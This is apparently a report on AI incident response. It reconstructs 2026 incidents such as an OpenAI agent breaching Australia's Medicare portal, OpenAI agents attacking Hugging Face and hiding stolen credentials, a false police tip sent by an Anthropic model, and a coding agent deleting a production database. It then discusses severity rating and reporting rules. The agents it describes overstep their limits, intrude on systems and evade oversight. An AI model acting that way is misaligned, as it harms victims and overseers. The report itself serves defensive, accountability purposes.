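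Critics objected that the public report, released in November, contained no indicators of compromise. These include internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other organisations can look for in their own logs. The report also claims Chinese sponsorship without giving evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so file fingerprints might have flagged many legitimate security tests. But the critics are right about internet addresses and domain names, which could have helped an organisation that had little else to search for because Anthropic had failed to identify it as a target.

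### The Medicare portal

An assessment can't begin until someone notices the incident, and nobody noticed for weeks after an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's products, to research medical spending. Before breaching the portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

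| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
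| 19 September | News of the breach reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

(Counts of 84 days to the email start from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another nine to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began the review after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

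OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's security team would probably have been quicker. TechRadar's contributor sensibly advises possible victims to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, but an organisation that has never dealt with OpenAI can hardly be expected to have arranged a contact there.

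The flaw let anyone send instructions to the server through the public website without a password. According to the email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access.

The delay made the exposure harder to assess because the flaw stayed open. By the time the agency confirmed the flaw, others could have been using it for at least 88 days, including about a month after OpenAI had documented the breach. OpenAI's transcripts can show what its own agent did, but the agency needed its own logs to check whether another intruder had used the same flaw. If it kept those logs for the usual 90 days, the records from 19 June would have expired before the technical briefing.

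KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that until that briefing, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing. It also reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 July, a month after the date in the government's documents. A team relying on his date would have searched the wrong month's logs.

Officials also checked the agent's contact with the websites of three other public bodies. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But at one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried to get non-public data. If the attempt failed, it did not expose the institute's data and Marles may be right about the harm, but it is still evidence that the agent is prone to seek non-public data.

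The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the information the agent accessed had since become public. The delay therefore seems to have done little damage, but neither OpenAI nor the government could have been sure of that in advance.

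### The false tip to the police

One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. By TechRadar's count, nobody detected it for 72 days, or until about 28 September.

This kind of harm is hard to trace because it continues through people's decisions. Within an hour, Anthropic could perhaps have withdrawn the tip with a phone call. After ten weeks, it would also need to know whether officers had opened a file, questioned anyone or passed the tip to another agency, and only the police could answer that. The police had no technical fault to notice, since a false tip from a model may look much like one from a person.

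Anthropic began searching its cyber tests just five days after the model sent the tip, but such a search can easily miss a model that does harm by sending an ordinary message. The retailer's search can easily miss this too, because its engineers have so far looked for wrong refunds. They should also list every message the agent sent to anyone who isn't a customer. A customer-service agent should send very few of these, so the engineers would spot one to a police force within minutes.

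## Assessing a model without the developer's access

Evidence of an AI incident is usually split among responders, as it was between Anthropic and the Philadelphia police, so each should start with whatever assessment its own access allows.

| Responder | What it can see | What it can test | Fastest useful assessment | Question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training history and its own transcripts | Any version of the model, with safeguards on or off | Replay the incident and search its records for similar cases | What happened inside other organisations' systems |
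| Business deploying the model | Its own prompts, harness, permissions and logs | An isolated copy of its agent | List what the agent could reach and compare its logs with other records, such as the payment ledger | Whether other customers' agents have the same fault |
| Affected third party | Its own systems and anything the agent left there | Its own defences | Find out what the agent touched and revoke exposed credentials | Whose agent it was and why it acted |
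| Outside evaluator | Public information and whatever the developer or deployer hands over | Models it can download or use through a public interface, and others by agreement | Run tests that it has already used on other models | Whether anyone withheld important records |
| Government body | Reports from companies and victims, and records it can legally demand | The same models as an evaluator, and others by agreement | Ask other organisations whether they have seen the same thing | How many incidents nobody has reported |

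The developer has the best access but still can't answer every question about an incident. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from users on public hosting sites, and that OpenAI can't tell whose they were because its systems can't match them to accounts. Outsiders sometimes find evidence too. According to the same article, the research lab Transluce documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to extract data from three institutions, including the University of New Mexico's digital library.

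### How Hugging Face investigated an unknown attacker

Hugging Face spent about a week in July 2026 investigating an attack without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It could have done so sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools picked up signs during the attack, but nobody combined them or rated them serious enough. About 44% of the 17,600 attacker's actions that Hugging Face later recovered took place on Saturday 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

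Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. Such filters later hindered OpenAI's outside investigators too. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident.

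Much of the detail came from some of the agents' own logs. Hugging Face retrieved these while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine the agents had taken over and used as a base, according to the company's timeline of 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most victims won't have such logs. A company that finds an intruder's base should normally ask the machine's owner or the police for the records, because entering someone else's machine can be illegal.

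The agents had also split up and encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the encryption key. A company that revoked only the credentials from the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also replaced other credentials as a precaution, so it didn't have to rely on having found every stolen one.

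The company could infer less about the attacker. It worked out that the attacker was an autonomous system, apparently built on a harness for security research. It didn't know which model the system used, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It didn't suggest the true explanation, which was that a developer was running its own test with the safeguards switched off. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

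Four days passed between the disclosure and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible:

- On 16 July Hugging Face published its disclosure. It included no account names or server addresses that a developer could have looked for in its own records.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.)
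- On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity in its test infrastructure. Its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face to get them revoked and learned that the company had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

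Hugging Face then told OpenAI that the same outside account, and the address of an OpenAI server, had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear when Hugging Face found the address. If Hugging Face found it before 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have solved the case immediately. OpenAI could also have searched its network records when it read that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, since it was running thousands of hacking agents at the time. An earlier match might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents took control of parts of its infrastructure.

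An affected organisation is more likely to identify the attacker if it sends the major developers a short list of the intruder's account names, server addresses and fingerprints of stolen credentials. Each developer can then search its records and say whether there is a match, without handing over a transcript. Guessing at the attacker is riskier, because a mistaken accusation during those four days could have caused an international crisis. Schneier suggests the attack itself would have caused one if the model had come from a Chinese company.

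Hugging Face also wrote in its timeline that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was a reasonable inference, since the only customer content they had opened was five datasets connected with such tests. But a victim can see from its logs which files an agent opened, but not why it opened them, and METR and Redwood later reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face's account was still the best available for a month. When Fortune (2026) compared the companies' publications in late July, Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI an update of seven bullet points.

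### Testing through a public interface

An outsider without access to records can often still use the product. Suppose a consumer group hears that the retailer's chatbot has told customers that the recalled heater is safe. Its staff can ask the chatbot themselves. If it gives the wrong answer, a saved copy with the date and time proves that it can do so, which may be enough to justify a warning. The test also covers the whole service that customers use, including any filters, which a developer's test of the model alone would miss.

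A wrong answer doesn't show where the fault lies, because the group can't see the retailer's instructions to the model (the system prompt), which might contain an old product list. To check, the group can ask about the heater in other products that use the same model, or use the model directly through its provider's paid interface. If only the retailer's chatbot is wrong, the retailer's prompt or data is the likelier cause. If they are all wrong, the model may have a more general problem. Providers can also add hidden instructions, so even the direct test may not show how the model behaves without them.

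Filters make a hazard look smaller than it is:

rate that testers see = rate at which the model misbehaves × share of bad replies that the filter misses

If a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations and a filter stops 95% of these replies, testers will see the advice in only 1% of conversations. In 100 tests, they would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. Someone who finds a wording that the filter doesn't recognise would get the dangerous advice 20% of the time. Refusals that always use the same words suggest that a filter is refusing rather than the model, but an outsider can rarely be certain.

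The product can also change during the test, especially after an incident, when the people in charge are trying to fix it. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 12 of 40 conversations on Monday and 2 of 40 on Wednesday. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so the group can be fairly confident that something has. The retailer may have corrected the prompt, or the provider may have replaced the model. To help distinguish these, the group can ask the same 20 questions unrelated to heaters each day. If those answers also change noticeably on Wednesday, a new model is a more likely explanation than a new line about heaters in the prompt.

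Some services also remember earlier conversations or treat accounts differently, so testers should use several new accounts and start a fresh conversation each time. They should avoid requests that could trigger real actions. Someone who tries the trick phrase on the retailer's live agent may receive a refund and could be accused of fraud. For that test, outsiders need the retailer to provide a copy of the agent.

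### Looking up earlier incidents

Responders can use incident databases to learn what went wrong in similar systems, which suggests causes to consider and things to check. The databases are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is.

The AI Incident Database is a good place for a business like the retailer to start. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes incidents as events that harm individuals and society. The database groups them by the kind of system involved, and its page *AI agent systems* includes, for example, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. In an MIT overview that uses a language model to classify the entries, almost all the incidents happened after deployment and only 2% before it, so a developer whose agent has escaped from a test will find few precedents there.

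*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The retailer's engineers could read this entry in a minute and check whether their own agent's login can reach the backups. They should look for the original news reports before relying on the stated cause, because an AI model wrote the summary and the OECD cautions against treating the monitor's content as its official view.

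The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is smaller and covers only autonomous agents. ITWeb reports that the database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The financial cases would interest the retailer most.

The security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives its figures as of 30 October 2026:

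| Measure | Manifold's figure |
|---|---|
| Incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 | 59 |
| Median time from the first action to disclosure | 70 days |
| Incidents whose disclosure names the exact model and version | 12% (about 7) |
| Incidents whose disclosure fully explains the root cause | 24% (about 14) |

A responder who finds five similar cases in the ledger can expect about one to include a full explanation, with a roughly 25% chance that none will. Without the exact model version, the responder also can't tell whether an earlier case involved the model they are using.

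Manifold specialises in AI security, so it has a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous and developers secretive. But its cases are public, so others can check them, and the low disclosure rates are believable. The median disclosure time of 70 days is probably too short. An incident from early September could be in the October figures only if someone disclosed it within about 60 days, and incidents that nobody has disclosed are missing. The median also includes the time a company took to notice an incident, so it's a poor measure of how long companies deliberately wait to report one.

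Databases can differ widely even on simple questions, such as how often an incident involves an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents in which 95% were unintentional. In MIT's overview, people caused about half of the incidents on purpose. MIT's data includes newer incidents, which may explain part of the difference, since cheap image and voice generators have made deliberate misuse much easier. The definitions probably differ too, because someone who makes a fake video causes harm on purpose without attacking any AI system. If the retailer used these figures to estimate the likelihood of fraud, it would start from either 5% or about 50%, so the payment ledger is a much better guide.

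Even the number of incidents is open to dispute. The security company Irregular argued that several public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because they came from a single evaluation scenario. A critic quoted by The Record replied that incidents with the same root cause can still be separate. Counting them once makes sense when looking for causes, but an estimate of the harm should count every organisation affected.

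Incident counts also depend on which companies publish their incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

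Better entries would help more than additional ones. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* requires a source and an exact quotation for each record, and records what the agent could access and whether a safeguard existed and worked. A responder can use those details to plan a test. This registry also comes from a company, so its choice of incidents deserves the same caution as Manifold's.

### What governments and developers have ready

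Government AI institutes can respond quickly when they have already built the tests, as UK AISI and CAISI had for Kimi K3. But developers generally decide whether the institutes can test commercial models without the usual filters. An institute that can test a model may still have no right to see the transcripts of an incident.

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for collaboration on AI cybersecurity. It had held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which it talked through responses to invented emergencies with companies and other agencies. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA will do with the information. It could help a company in Hugging Face's position to reach other possible victims. It is less helpful to the retailer if its agent malfunctioned without being attacked.

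Leading developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe exchanges about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It warns governments not to assume that requiring companies to report incidents makes anyone able to respond to them. This is a fair point, since OpenAI's email reporting an incident to the Medicare agency went unread for almost 36 hours. The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave too little time for analysis, but its members have an interest in longer deadlines, and a company could meet a short one by sending a first report marked as incomplete.

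*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) proposes a fuller set of measures for cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Governments and developers would agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Developers would write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources, and set up disclosure channels and protection for developers' employees who raise concerns.

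Protected channels for employees may be the most useful of these proposals for outsiders, because they don't depend on the company choosing to disclose information. A team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages by late May, almost two months before the public knew anything. Nothing suggests that anyone on the team wanted to go outside the company, but a protected channel would have given them that option.

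Brennen describes exercises by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are using it on a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The participants have 60 minutes to deal with it. In-Q-Tel also recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. The plan should cover what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause of an incident, which can take weeks.

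Exercises like this can show that nobody knows who may switch a system off, or that two departments each expect the other to call the vendor. Organisations can fix such problems with little effort before an incident. Exercises have not shown that participants can find the cause of a real AI incident, since the organisers invent the facts and hand them out. No published study seems to compare how organisations handle real AI incidents with and without prior exercises.

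The retailer could learn more from a practical test. One engineer secretly plants a fault in an isolated copy of the agent, such as a misleading paragraph in a product review, and gives colleagues the logs. The retailer then measures how long they take to find the fault and whether they first report the wrong cause. It can also send a test message to its model provider's emergency contact on a Saturday night and time the reply.

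### Whether investigators should have a right of access

After OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, AI executives publicly demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it 36 days after its first announcement. METR and Redwood had examined the transcripts by then, but only because OpenAI had invited them.

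Supporters of a guaranteed right of access argue that other organisations can't wait for the developer to offer it, because they need to know whether the same agents reached them and whether a model they use has the same fault. Often they can find this out only from the developer's records, and the developer has the most to lose from answering frankly. Ezell and colleagues have described which records investigators would need, but keeping those records does little good if the developer can refuse to show them. Manifold's figures suggest that voluntary disclosures usually leave out the cause.

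Developers have three main objections.

Developers' transcripts can reveal trade secrets, such as training methods and unreleased products. An evaluator who reads them may be advising a competitor a month later.

Access can also create security risks. The July transcripts contained passwords for real accounts and working attacks on software, so every extra copy would have been worth stealing. If one government can demand such records, others may demand them too, including some that would use them for attacks.

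The developer also faces legal exposure. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer hacking. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company. In its report, OpenAI says it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the findings out of court. If investigators could pass everything they read to prosecutors and claimants, staff might write less down, and the next investigation would have worse evidence.

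The first two objections are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. A few vetted investigators can read the records on the developer's premises, with any working passwords and attack code they don't need removed. METR and Redwood's visits to OpenAI showed that this is practical, at least with a willing company.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with, but US aviation law offers a partial solution. It prevents people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can still obtain much of the underlying evidence in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents would make developers less afraid of an honest investigation, but victims seeking compensation might have to reconstruct what the investigators already knew.

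For the first few days, a much narrower right would probably be enough. An affected organisation could send a government body the account names, server addresses and credential fingerprints from its logs. The body would pass them to the major developers, which would have to preserve any matching records and reply within, say, 48 hours. If the body doubted a reply, it could inspect the records. Developers would reveal very little, and competitors couldn't use the questions to probe each other. This might have connected OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face by 18 July, assuming Hugging Face had found the outside account by the time of its disclosure.

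## Rating severity and deciding whom to alert

An organisation that asks a developer or a government body for help has to say how urgent its problem is, usually before it knows the cause. A severity rating lets people who haven't read the evidence decide what to deal with first. It has to combine six things:

- Harm so far. The retailer's agent has paid out $37,600.
- Plausible further harm. The agent may also have read stored bank details.
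- Reach, meaning how many people, organisations and countries the hazard could affect.
- Reversibility. The retailer may get some of its money back, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's bank details.
- Speed, meaning how fast the harm grows compared with how fast responders can act.
- Confidence in the evidence for each of the other five.

### Why one score can mislead

In the two invented incidents below, responders have rated everything except confidence from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

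| | Travel company | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent cancelled 5,000 hotel bookings overnight. It is now off, and staff can rebook most guests. | A chatbot told one customer to double a dose of blood thinner. The customer checked with a pharmacist first. The chatbot is still running. |
| Harm so far | 4 | 1 |
| Plausible further harm | 2 | 5 |
| Reach | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 3 | 5 |
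| Speed | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The travel company can spend the day finding rooms. The pharmacy should turn off its chatbot within minutes and warn the company that supplied it, because the next customer may not check its answer. Responders would treat the two incidents alike if they looked only at the totals, and would deal with the hotel bookings first if they looked only at the harm so far.

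Including confidence in the score makes this worse. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has copied a dangerous model's weights, a theft that would rate 5, and is certain that a chatbot has caused a problem that rates 1. Multiplying severity by probability gives 1 in both cases, but the possible theft needs several engineers tonight, while the chatbot problem can wait until Monday.

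Responders should therefore record potential harm and confidence separately. The retailer's next report could include these lines:

- Harm so far: level 2 of 5, high confidence (source: payment ledger).
- Potential harm: level 4, low confidence. The agent had access to stored bank details, and nobody knows whether it read them.
- What would change this: the database's access log, expected at 15:00.

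### Starting from the worst case

To rate potential harm, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, start from the worst case that is consistent with the first reports. They express irreversibility as a fraction, *D*, which is 0 if responders can undo all of the harm and 1 if they can undo none of it. They estimate it by asking four questions in order:

1. Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm?
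2. Can the people responsible regain control of the system?
3. Can they restore its earlier technical state, such as its weights and data?
4. Can society recover, for example by regaining trust in an institution?

Responders can often answer the first question within hours, but answering the fourth may take years. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the third and fourth questions too, because people can't restore a system they don't control.

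The first rating uses the highest value that *D* could plausibly take. The retailer doesn't yet know whether it can recover any of the refunds, so it starts at 1. If the banks later return 60% of the money, *D* falls to 0.4. Gomez and colleagues also give a formula for the eventual loss:

loss = (cost per case × number of cases × *D*) + cost of getting back to a working state

The 412 refunds averaged $91.26 and repairing the agent would cost $5,000, for a total of about $42,600. Because some of the refunded money came back, the retailer would lose about $20,000.

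The argument for starting with a high severity rating comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, it is worth keeping options open until more is known. If the pharmacy rates its incident too low, it may lose the chance to prevent a death, but if it rates the incident too high, it can correct the rating the same afternoon.

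Almost any AI incident has a frightening worst case in the first hour, and people who receive ten worst-case ratings a week will stop reacting to them. Whoever assigns a worst-case rating should state the evidence that makes the worst case plausible and set a time by which someone must confirm or lower the rating.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues also developed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They borrowed from the rules for disease outbreaks, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear accidents, and reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight. Responders work through these in order until they reach one of three results: *escalate* if countries need to coordinate, *alert* if others need information or support, and *discard* if neither applies.

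| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI involvement | AI was part of the causal chain, even if confidence is low | Discard if not met |
| 2. Scope | No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use | Discard if not met |
| 3. Immediate danger | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or a developer that can't confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system | Escalate |
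| 4. Pattern | The same cause as another incident within about 30 days (shared technology), 60 days (similar use or users) or 90 days (similar behaviour in different models) | Rate the incidents together |
| 5. Severity | Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category of harm | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Confirmed harm in two or more countries, or harm that is spreading across borders and either needs action abroad or is irreversible | Escalate |
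| 7. Permanent harm | The incident is contained, but permanent damage in one country affects others | Escalate |
| 8. Near miss | The event could have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries | Alert |

Criterion 3 doesn't require harm to have happened. Similarly, under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report a single case of smallpox however mild the outbreak looks. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may see its model help someone design a weapon, but it won't see what the person does next.

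They then applied the criteria, as of April 2026, to ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Huge numbers, with investigations in 12 jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Reported deaths and hospital admissions across many cases |
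| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A series of linked incidents in several countries |
| Russian disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Damage to many models that is very hard to undo |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers reported it before any known misuse |
| An agent's personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer | Alert | One victim, but other agents could do the same |
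| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Reported use of AI to choose military targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats, but AI did not cause the attack |

Small changes to the facts would have altered several results. If someone had used any of Moltbook's about 1.5 million exposed access tokens to move money, the incident would have escalated. The ricin case would have gone straight to escalation under criterion 3 if it had been confirmed that an AI model helped.

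Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which criterion led to the escalation of three of the five escalated incidents. In one place they write that the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, but in their detailed results they write that it escalated because it reached level 4. The second account fits their criteria better, since Anthropic never lost control of Claude. In one passage they attribute the escalation of the deepfakes and the psychological harm to the severity threshold. In another they write that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category, and that both escalated because they crossed borders. If the second passage is right, a national regulator that copied only the severity threshold would not escalate either incident.

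The severity scale is a likely source of the trouble. Its five levels come from MIT's AI Risk Repository and are based on earlier work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The description of level 4 relies on tangible outcomes, so distress, humiliation and emotional dependence don't fit it. Level 3 ratings in several categories don't add up to a level 4, and the scale treats harm to a child the same as harm to an adult.

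The discarded cases show other gaps. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the military case would have rated 5, the highest in the set. They discard it under exclusions in existing law, although they say they exclude no domain themselves, so another team could reasonably have kept it. They suggest referring such cases to defence bodies, and ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. That status seems sensible, because the ricin suspect's chat history could have changed the result within days.

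The time limits in criterion 4 also caused a problem. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors connected the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, when the 90-day limit had passed, and the framework has no way to reopen a case. Developers could not have made the connection from their own data.

### Harm that never stops

After the test, Gomez and colleagues proposed additions to the framework, most of which they leave for future work. One is to raise the rating when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. The most substantial deals with harm that has no beginning or end. For example, OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which is more than 500,000 people. Counting this as an incident would create a permanent alarm, which is useless, but if it isn't counted, the authorities will never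 hear about it.

Banks face constant fraud, so they track their losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot company could do the same with worrying conversations. Suppose it has a million users a week, and 0.07% of them, or 700, normally have such conversations. If the cases are independent, chance alone would make the weekly count vary by about √700, or 26. The company could investigate any count above 780, which exceeds the normal level by about three times that variation. A service with 10,000 users would expect seven cases, and its count would have to roughly double before anyone could be confident that something had changed. Small services would therefore need to pool their data.

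This method would detect a harmful model update within a week or two. It doesn't show whether the normal level is acceptable, which each developer currently decides for itself. Developers also measure different things. Anthropic, for example, counts conversations that could severely "disempower" users, such as by distorting their view of reality. It found fewer than one such conversation in 1,000.

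### How much the test proves

The team that designed the criteria also applied them, and it acknowledges that others might judge some cases differently. The larger weakness is that most of the ten incidents had already attracted wide attention, so the test can't show how many trivial incidents the criteria would escalate.

Criterion 6 could escalate a great many incidents because, read literally, it covers any confirmed harm in two countries. If an airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about baggage fees that cost one passenger in France and another in Belgium $20 each, the case would call for international coordination. Adding a minimum severity to criterion 6 would fix this. One summary of the framework requires both level 4 and cross-border spread, but under that rule neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm would escalate if they had reached only level 3.

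### What other scales measure

| Scale | What it rates | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's severity scale | Harm that has happened, in each category | Level 4: serious, potentially lasting impact |
| OECD's proposed tiers | The whole event, as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster | Disaster: large-scale, potentially irreversible harm |
| EU rules for financial firms (DORA) | Disruption of a critical computer service | More than 100,000 clients or 10% of users, over 24 hours, or over €100,000 |
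| California's threshold for catastrophic risk | Mass harm from a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A flaw in software | 9 to 10: critical |

The EU's financial rules are the easiest to apply quickly, because a bank can look up how many clients an outage affected. They also require firms to add up incidents that share a cause. California's thresholds are just as clear but much higher. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

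CVSS scores measure how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and what this would allow, not what anyone has done with it. A newer project, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), adds features of AI agents, such as their autonomy and access to tools, but it still rates flaws rather than incidents. The flaw in Australia's Medicare portal, which anyone could exploit without a password, would probably score close to 10, although the incident seems to have done little damage. A flaw with a modest score can also cause a major incident if a million customers use the product. Responders can use a vulnerability score to estimate potential harm, but shouldn't enter it as the severity of the incident.

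### Reporting deadlines

Some laws force an early judgement because their reporting deadlines are shorter than most investigations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describe the main deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
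|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | Voluntary, and available since July 2025 |
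| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little effect until those duties begin. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with these duties, while others must show this in some other way. The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

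Companies can't normally finish an investigation within these limits. Anthropic took six weeks to change its mind about why its models had attacked outside systems. The first report to an authority should therefore separate what the company knows from what it suspects, as the retailer's first report did. The Code makes this easier because a company can report when a causal link is only reasonably likely, and because reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

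For many incidents, however, the time limit never begins to run. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has occurred, and so do three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
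- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour.

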